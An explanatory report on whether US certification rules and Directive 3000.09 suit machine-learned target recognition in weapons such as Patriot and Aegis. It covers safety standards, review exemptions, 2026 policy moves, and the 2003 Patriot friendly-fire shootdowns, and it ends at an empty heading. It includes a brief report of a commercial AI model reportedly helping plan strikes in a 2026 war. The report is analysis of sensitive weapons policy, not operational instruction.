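# Which assumptions behind the certification of automated weapons fail for machine-learned systems

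## What does it mean to certify an automated weapon, and what changes when part of it is learned?

An automated weapon carries out some steps of an attack without a person performing them. The standard examples are two American air defence systems, Patriot and Aegis. Patriot, which the US Army and many allies use on land, combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Aegis does a similar job aboard US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Each can find and follow an object in the sky, classify it as friendly or hostile and, in its most automatic modes, fire at it unless the crew intervenes. Militaries automated this work because an incoming missile may leave a crew only seconds to respond.

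Before an automated weapon reaches a unit, engineers, testers, safety officials and lawyers each have to approve it. The United States issues no single certificate at the end, so "certification" here means the whole series of approvals. These approvals were developed for software that people wrote as explicit instructions. In newer systems, the component that recognises or selects targets may instead be learned, which means that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules an engineer wrote. The offices and paperwork stay largely the same, but the assumptions about software behind them may no longer hold.

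### From requirement to fielding

A weapons programme starts with requirements that state which targets the weapon must deal with, at what ranges and heights, in what weather, and how well. The stated range of conditions and targets is the weapon's operating envelope. Engineers then divide the requirements into specifications for each part, down to individual software functions. Verification checks that the system matches its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A program that correctly implements a poor description of a missile passes verification but fails validation.

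Safety analysis runs alongside the design work. It is governed by the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), as amended by *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). The standard defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, so accidentally shooting down a friendly aircraft counts as one. For hardware, analysts rate each hazard by severity and probability. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, and a hazard that could cause a death or a loss of $10 million or more is catastrophic. Probability runs from frequent to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million.

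The probability scale does not work for software. A maker of valves can count how many valves have failed. A piece of targeting code is specific to one system and has no such record, and the standard rules out estimating its failure rate from historical data. Analysts ask instead how much control the software has over something dangerous. The answer, combined with severity, sets how closely the developer must examine the program. These are the results for software whose failure could kill:

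| Control category | What the software does | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no chance for anyone or anything to step in safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays a warning on which an operator must act at once | The same as for category 1 |
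| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups for each hazard | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator's response | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
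| 5. No safety impact | None of the above | None |

The top two rows call for the same work. Software that fires by itself gets no closer inspection than software that puts an urgent warning in front of an operator. (The labels are specific to this standard; "semi-autonomous" has another meaning in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.)

Under the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), developers list the hazards, identify the software functions that could contribute to each, and write safety requirements to counter them. They trace each requirement back to its hazard and forward to the design and the code. They also analyse the code of the most critical functions. Once the weapon is in service, they reassess the hazards whenever someone proposes a change.

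A programme that skips the checks in the top two rows can still go ahead, but it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal case for accepting a high risk. An official with the right authority must accept any remaining risk before the weapon exposes anyone to it. The government keeps a record of the system configuration behind that decision for as long as the weapon exists.

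Testing supplies much of the evidence for certification. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes three kinds. In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers examine the design before initial production. In operational testing, government testers put the weapon through realistic conditions, with ordinary crews, before full-rate production. Live-fire testing assesses how well the weapon survives attack and destroys its targets. A Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational and live-fire testing, and by law it must approve the operational test plans of major programmes. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered that office to drop any function the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff. In November 2025 he called for less test oversight across the department.

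Other bodies review the weapon too. The Navy has a standing Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. The Army calls its fielding approval "materiel release". *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, places safety certification alongside other certifications in that process. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the others: cybersecurity, the ability to work with other forces' systems, airworthiness for anything that flies, and approval under Directive 3000.09 where it applies. Military lawyers ask the narrower question of whether the law of war prohibits the weapon itself, for example because nobody could aim it at a particular military target. The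 commander at the time judges separately whether a given attack is lawful.

The last step is the decision to field the weapon, that is, to put it into operational use with units. Officials are currently under pressure to make this decision quickly, at least for counter-drone weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approvals for these weapons in September 2026. Under his memo, one joint task force will hold the common hazard assessments and technical data for all their safety reviews (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A revised version, issued in November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and still requires them to send completed legal reviews to the department's General Counsel (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).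 The safety and legal reviews therefore remain, but refusing a request now counts against the official who refuses it.

### One track, two designs

Suppose a radar has picked up an object, and the computer has joined successive echoes into a track, a running record of the object's position. The software must then decide whether the object is a ballistic missile.

In the written design, an engineer supplies the rule. To use invented figures, the rule might classify a track as a missile if it is moving faster than 1,000 metres per second, is above 10 kilometres, and is descending at more than 40 degrees. A reviewer can check that the code matches the rule. A tester knows the right answer to every test in advance and can check each threshold, for example by entering speeds of 999 and 1,001 metres per second. The rule can still give the wrong answer. If a radar fault triples the apparent speed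 of a jet diving at 400 metres per second, and the jet meets the other two conditions, the computer will classify it as a missile. But an engineer can trace the error to the bad measurement or to the threshold that the measurement crossed.

In the learned design nobody writes that sentence. Developers gather thousands of tracks, recorded or simulated, and attach a label to each: missile or not. They set some aside for testing, commonly 10 to 30 per cent according to the Department of Defense guidebook, and train on the rest. The simplest possible model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score *p* between 0 and 1:

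*z* = *a* × speed + *b* × height + *c* × angle + *d*

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

At first the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are useless. For each example, the training program computes a penalty, which is −ln(*p*) if the track was a missile and −ln(1 − *p*) if it was not. A missile with a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. The program adjusts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* slightly in whatever direction lowers the total penalty, and repeats this until performance stops improving on examples held out from training. Machine-learning developers call this check on held-out examples "validation", but it is much narrower than the validation of a weapon.

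A model with four weights is almost as easy to understand as the rule. Models that recognise objects in images can have hundreds of millions of weights, and individual weights have no plain meaning. The same data may also produce a different model on each training run. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, instructs testers to allow for this variation.

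The finished model is then tested on data it has not seen. The manual calls for a test set that developers and testers share, and an independent set that developers never see, which includes some examples unlike anything in the training data. Somebody also has to choose a threshold, say 0.95, above which the software will treat a track as a missile.

If a test set of 10,000 tracks contains 100 missiles, and a classifier flags 98 of them along with 20 other objects, its recall (the share of missiles it finds) is 98 per cent and its precision (the share of its alarms that are right) is 83 per cent. Its accuracy over all the tracks is 99.8 per cent, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent. A commander cannot tell from these figures whether the 20 other objects were decoys or airliners. Raising the threshold for an alarm would usually mean fewer false alarms but more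 missed missiles. Researchers at CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also caution that technical scores for a component or a system may not correspond directly to performance in operations.

### Which parts are learned today

Learning and autonomy are separate properties. Patriot and Aegis, which entered service in the 1980s with rules that engineers had written, can fire automatically. An image recogniser that only suggests targets to an analyst is a learned system, but it does not fire weapons. The term "artificial intelligence" is a poor way to identify learned systems, because it also covers expert systems and other hand-written programs, which the Department of Defense classes in its guidebook as "just software" for testing purposes.

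Learned parts seem to be most common at the start of the chain, where a system interprets images or signals. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, applies computer vision to imagery to pick out possible targets for human analysts. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September 2026 hearing in Washington where critics of such tools raised that concern.

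Test policy follows the same pattern. The Department of Defense manual concentrates on supervised learning, or training on labelled examples, as the most mature area. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns how to reach a goal through repeated attempts, until test procedures for them mature. Yet the guidebook, published two months later, lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the applications of reinforcement learning. The guidebook doesn't identify any particular weapon, so this list is better evidence of what developers are pursuing than of what is in service.

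Written code generally still handles the rest: it steers the interceptor, enforces no-fire zones, sends the coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer, and runs the interlocks that hold back a launch. Outsiders can seldom tell exactly which parts of a given weapon are learned, because manufacturers disclose little. The Department of Defense acknowledges that in some programmes even government testers cannot query the learned model on its own. There is also no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed this lack of a shared meaning.

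### Five assumptions

The approvals depend on assumptions about software, tests and crews that the designers of the approval process rarely had to state. Five of these assumptions are directly relevant to a learned component.

1. Engineers can write down what correct behaviour is and check the software against it. Safety analysts need this in order to trace a requirement to particular lines of code. With the three-condition rule they have lines to point to. With the classifier they have a set of weights and a test score.

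2. Tests within the operating envelope predict how the weapon will behave in use. Nobody can fire at every kind of target in every kind of weather, so testers sample the envelope and assume that behaviour between the sampled points resembles behaviour at them. They also assume that the war will resemble the envelope.

3. Testers can run enough tests to show that wrong engagements are rare. Live firings are expensive, and a wrong engagement ought to be an unusual event, which leaves the problem of how many clean trials count as evidence.

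4. The version that officials approved is the version that crews use. Risk acceptance under MIL-STD-882E refers to a documented configuration. Weapons software has always had updates, but developers may want to retrain a model whenever new data arrive, and one retraining can alter every weight at once.

5. A trained operator will catch the machine's errors. Part of what moves a software function down the table of control categories, towards lighter checks, is the presence of a person who can step in. The same Department of Defense standard puts procedures and training at the bottom of its ranking of ways to reduce a risk, and it advises programmes not to rely on them alone where a failure could kill.

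## What does Directive 3000.09 require, and how has it changed since 2012?

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Like the table of software control categories, the directive sorts systems by how much a person can still do once the system is running. The category does not depend on how engineers built the system, so a Patriot battery that classified tracks with a trained model would fall in the same category as one that used hand-written rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) likewise notes that the definitions depend mainly on the operator's role rather than on how sophisticated the technology is.

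The directive sets design and testing rules for all the weapons it covers and requires high-level approval for some of them. The primer also corrects the common misreading that the directive bans fully autonomous weapons.

### Who selects the target

The directive categorizes weapon systems by whether the system or an operator selects the targets. It defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected.

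Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends largely on the word "specific". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An officer who picks out four tanks on a screen and launches a missile at them is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer instead sends a missile into a valley to find and strike any tank of a given model, the weapon is autonomous, even if it carries the same sensor.

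| Category | Who selects the target | Usual shorthand | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Human in the loop | No, provided the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can step in and stop it | Human on the loop | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Human out of the loop | Yes |

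(Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers, also escape the review.)

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as the operator decides what to attack. "Fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous, although nobody controls them after launch. For those, the directive relies on crews following procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's sensor switches on. A learned component could therefore do nearly all the target recognition in a weapon that never goes to senior review.

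The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or any system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion gave rise to the current argument over targeting software.

### Duties that apply to every covered weapon

The directive's best-known requirement is that designers allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes it as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of a single weapon. Human judgment covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. On this reading, a commander who switches an air defence system to automatic for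 ten minutes, knowing that no friendly aircraft are in the sector, may have exercised enough judgment without approving any individual shot.

Directive 3000.09 defines a class of weapons that select and engage targets by themselves and sets out how to get one approved. It does not require a human operator to be in the loop, though Pentagon officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. In June 2026, an unnamed official told the news outlet NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

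The other design requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Its controls must be readily understandable to a trained operator, show the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, to a degree that fits the harm a mistaken attack could do. This is much harder to achieve for a model with hundreds of millions of weights than for a rule with three conditions.

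The directive requires every covered weapon to go through verification, validation, and developmental and operational testing, whichever acquisition route the programme takes. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour, allow for an enemy who adapts, and test again after changes. They must reach "sufficient confidence", which the directive does not quantify. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering must oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive sets none.

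### The senior review

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs the approval of three officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the same both times: the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest officer in the US military. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

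At the first review, officials have only a design and plans to examine. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that the test plans are adequate, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A monitoring scheme must be in place to detect changes in the system's environment, its input data and the way units use it. The lawyers must also have finished their review.

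A modified version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. The directive gives no test for "substantially", so it is unclear how much a model can be retrained before it needs new reviews.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver covers only the section on the review and the paragraph that requires it. The testing requirements and each military service's separate duty to carry out a legal review appear elsewhere in the directive, so they still apply.

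Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it or would in the future. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

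### The exemption for defending ships and bases

The exemption that matters most for Patriot and Aegis covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons used in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time to respond or involve more incoming weapons than a crew could handle one by one. The weapon must be defending an installation, ship, vehicle or aircraft with people in it. Its targets must be "materiel", a term defined in the Pentagon's dictionary rather than in the directive. Presumably this includes crewed aircraft as well as missiles, since the aircraft itself is equipment.

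The directive names no weapon, but the description closely fits both Patriot and Aegis. Patriot batteries guard bases, and Aegis guards the ship that carries it and others nearby. Both qualify because of what they defend and because an operator can stop them. Neither can use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, even if crews approve most shots themselves, because that exemption excludes any weapon with an autonomous mode.

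There are sensible reasons to treat such weapons differently. The crew of a ship under missile attack may not have time to select targets individually. A weapon that fires only at objects that appear to be attacking a defended place can also hit fewer things by mistake than a drone sent to search for targets. But the argument relies on the operator being able to intervene, and it was easier to accept when the supervised software followed rules that people had written.

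Suppose the Army replaced Patriot's hand-written missile classifier with a trained one. The battery would still defend the same base against the same attacks, and its crew could still intervene. The directive requires senior review of a modified older weapon only if its intended use falls outside the exemptions. Patriot's intended use would not have changed, so no under secretary would have to review the new version. If a contractor made the same substitution in a previously approved attack drone, the new algorithms could trigger two new reviews. The directive therefore requires the least senior review of learned target recognition in the two weapons that have already shot down friendly and civilian aircraft.

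An exempt weapon is still subject to the ordinary acquisition approvals, the testing duties and all of the directive's requirements for AI. Officials must document why it does not need the review, before formal development and again before fielding. A regional commander would need specific approval before using the weapon outside the exempt purposes, for instance to hunt aircraft far from anything it was defending.

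### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Pentagon officials played down the 2023 revision. Michael Horowitz, who ran the policy office responsible for it, called it "not a major policy change". He told reporters that the revision was due because the Department of Defense has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years (Breaking Defense, 2023). In the department's own account, another official described it as "a clarification, not a major change".

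The department had also amended the 2012 text in May 2017, but that amendment appears to have been administrative. The 2023 version cancels the issue of November 2012, and officials introducing it spoke of a policy that had stood for a decade, which they probably would not have done if the policy had been rewritten in 2017.

The definition of an autonomous weapon system has barely changed since 2012. The original, as quoted that year by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), ended with the words "a human operator". The 2023 text has "an operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" does not change the meaning. The directive also still includes the duty to allow appropriate levels of human judgment. Most of the new material concerns procedure, exemptions or AI.

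The revision set up an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the offices of the reviewing officials, the General Counsel, the test office, the Joint Staff and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The group advises programmes on whether they need senior review and helps them prepare for it. The directive now also includes a flowchart for deciding whether review is needed. Review is a weaker safeguard if programmes don't know how to request it, and Breaking Defense quoted one person familiar with the process who said it had been unclear whom a programme should talk to.

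The 2012 directive exempted supervised weapons that defended crewed platforms and installations. The 2023 version also covers networked defence, in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the place it protects, and adds an exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. The justification for this last exemption is weaker, because acting fast to defend a vehicle with nobody aboard saves equipment rather than lives.

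On AI, the Department of Defense added several duties:

- Any use of AI in a covered weapon must be consistent with five ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020. They call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable; the last means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that misbehaves.
- Testers must verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements" and that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data.
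- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer must issue guidance on testing AI in weapons.

Before a system is fielded, reviewers check the requirement to watch for changes in its input data. This requirement makes most sense for learned components, whose performance depends on their data. But the directive never mentions machine learning, and its glossary spells out "AI" without defining it, so the same clauses could cover both a hand-written expert system and a neural network.

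The directive also splits the job of writing requirements. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For AI, the under secretary works with the AI office on testable requirements for implementing the ethical principles. The split may only be a division of work between two offices, but it means that the directive requires a testable specification of the radar and the launcher, while for the learned part it requires a testable version of words like "traceable" and "reliable". The first of the five assumptions is that a system can be checked against a written specification. That assumption is weakest for the learned part, which is also where the policy is vaguest.

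### The 2026 order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the memorandum's purpose as speeding up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. It also gives the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires him to review it every year after that.

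The 90 days ran out on 3 September. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner that week, described the update as still to come, and by early December there was no reliable public report that the Pentagon had issued one. A new text may exist, but the department cleared the 2023 directive for public release and briefed reporters on it, so a completed replacement would probably have become public. For now, the 2023 version is the one to use.

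Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026) cited the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked whether anyone had had time to analyse how a rushed revision would affect American troops. His main worry was friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also warned that the United States could lose bases or overflight rights after a bad incident on an ally's territory, which gives an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. He asked six questions, the first about how the new directive will prevent friendly fire and others about sabotage, briefings for allies and staff assigned to reducing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June and had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

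Gallego was criticising a document that nobody outside the Pentagon had seen, and a short deadline alone does not mean weaker safeguards. Horowitz, who has since left government, told NOTUS that he was not especially concerned, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. He also said that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, thought that any policy on AI would be outdated within six months. If Rounds is right, reviewing the policy every year is better than reviewing it every ten. But yearly reviews also give officials more chances to loosen the rules, and the cuts to the Pentagon's test office suggest that they are currently inclined to do so.

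### What Congress has required so far

Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, so the Department of Defense can change it without a vote in Congress. Congress has so far responded mostly by requiring the department to keep it informed. The Congressional Research Service lists three duties. These include requirements that the Secretary of Defense notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, explaining the reasons, and report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

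The third duty is to report waivers. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, requires the Secretary to report any waiver within 30 days, with the rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement also covers any successor directive, so a rewrite under NSPM-11 would not remove it. However, the notice comes after the waiver, when the weapon may already be in use. A weapon that is exempt from senior review also needs no waiver, so a learned classifier in Patriot would not trigger a notice.

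The bills for fiscal 2027 would go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June, which would write the existing review process into law and set criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, and switch to manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text draws mainly on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and partly on one by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly's bill was meant to keep authority over lethal force with humans, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

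These requirements specify what an operator must be able to do more precisely than the directive does, but, as NOTUS points out, they don't settle how much judgment is "appropriate". The committee also assigns the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check that covered systems work in realistic conditions. By Liang's account, the Pentagon proposed this year to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A stricter legal standard would achieve little if the office that applies it lost most of its funding.

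The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on the night of 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). It would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the content to the department. The House bill also contains measures to speed up the purchase of autonomous systems, according to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to put strong safeguards in the final act. Congress had not finished the bill by early December.

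### Is targeting software a weapon?

The update, whenever it comes, will have to address software that helps choose targets but does not fire weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is now a weapon system in its own right, and that the definition should change to cover it. Tan wants to update the existing definitions rather than replace them.

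Suppose a planning tool processes drone video and intercepted signals and gives an officer a ranked list of twelve buildings. The officer approves the third, and an aircraft drops a guided bomb on its coordinates. Under the 2023 directive, the strike doesn't count as autonomous because a person selected the target. The tool on its own is probably not a weapon system, in which case none of the directive's duties apply to it, including testing. If engineers had built the tool into the aircraft's weapon controls, it would be one of the aids that a semi-autonomous weapon may contain. The directive would then require testing but not senior review.

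The CSIS proposal would bring the tool under the directive wherever engineers put it. That would be an improvement, because a wrong recommendation can destroy the wrong building even if the bomb works perfectly. But the tool would not automatically get a senior review. The officer still selects the target, so the tool would most naturally count as semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. The under secretaries would review the tool only if the Pentagon treated the officer's approval as a formality. Whether it is one depends on how officers behave, which no definition can settle in advance.

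A narrower update could keep the three categories and define more exactly when a recommendation becomes a selection. For example, a tool could count as selecting targets if the officer sees only its conclusion, and as recommending them if the officer also sees the evidence. That would help with borderline cases, but the directive would still not cover a tool that counts as recommending targets, however badly its developers had tested it.

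NOTUS reports that troops used commercial AI models to help identify likely targets in the 2026 war with Iran, and that one of them, Anthropic's Claude, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. This use came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. The account does not establish that an AI model picked the school, but it shows that a fatal error can occur when a person or a model draws up the target list, well before any weapon is involved.

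The software may not need to be called a weapon to be regulated. The Senate bill would cover planning tools directly, by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process incorporates appropriate human judgment. Gallego's first question also covers targeting recommendations from decision-support software, alongside weapons. The Pentagon could similarly apply the directive's testing duties to any software that nominates targets, and reserve senior review for weapons that fire without an operator's selection. That would close the larger gap for planning tools. It would not address a learned classifier in Patriot or Aegis, which are plainly weapons already and would still be exempt from the review.

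## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. Engineers had written the rules that Patriot's software used to classify targets, so these incidents show how well the approval process handled the kind of software it was designed for.

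### How Patriot classifies a track

In 2003, a Patriot battery's control station was a van with a crew of two. A battalion headquarters coordinated several batteries and passed on what other radars detected.

The computer compares each track's height, speed and direction with stored criteria for different kinds of target. The two relevant kinds are ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, the latter of which home in on a radar's transmissions. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the computer also takes account of whether the object answers an IFF (identification friend or foe) query. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much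 weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is silent too.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the crew can abort the missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, calls the automatic mode mostly all-or-none in *Patriot Wars* (2017), because it gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

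According to one of the contractor's engineers, Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because it would fire only in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more objects to confuse with a missile. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but that changed once Patriot was also used against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step of an interception. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

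In 2003 the Patriot batteries were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), an outside panel that advises the Pentagon, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. A friendly aircraft was therefore in danger mainly if the computer classified it as a missile.

### The Tornado, 22–23 March

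Shortly before 3 a.m. Kuwait time on 23 March, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base. As the second one began its descent, a Patriot battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no answer. The Patriot crew fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence.

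The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the computer's criteria were very broad, covering many different such missiles in use around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. McCarthy (2013), in the MIT master's thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, describes the Tornado's approach as a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until close to the runway and then dives.

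The Patriot crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no data link to battalion headquarters and could not see the wider air picture. They could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, so Mode 4 was the only electronic check. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit did not always display, and the aircraft's crew did not know it was failing to answer the query. The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but loading them might not have helped if the whole IFF unit had lost power.

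The Ministry of Defence gives the Patriot crew's decision time as about one minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for taking soldiers' abilities and limits into account when it develops equipment.) The two figures may measure different things, such as the time since the symbol appeared and the time left in which a shot would still work. The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have waited briefly if it had a minute, but probably not if it had only 10 seconds. Even a minute may have been too short to get an answer from headquarters over the relay.

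Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and a prominent critic of Patriot, doubted the official account. In The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), he pointed out that the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American HARM, which flies at about Mach 2, whereas the Tornado was flying at no more than about Mach 0.8. He wanted the Army to explain how software could confuse the two. The criteria may have been broad enough to cover slower missiles, in which case a subsonic jet could have met them, but the thresholds are not public. Postol also inferred that the battery's data recorder was not running. If he was right, the evidence for what the display showed comes largely from the crew. The case for a fault in the Tornado's IFF is stronger, since the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during its mission.

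### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an AGM-88 HARM missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one. The Defense Science Board likewise described the target as a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

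Much less is publicly known about what happened on the ground. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and that the system wrongly identified the F-16 as hostile. If so, how long the crew had to decide hardly matters, because nobody was at the console to see the display or stop a launch. The current Directive 3000.09 would count such a battery as operator-supervised, because the battery's design allows an operator to intervene.

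### The F/A-18, 2 April

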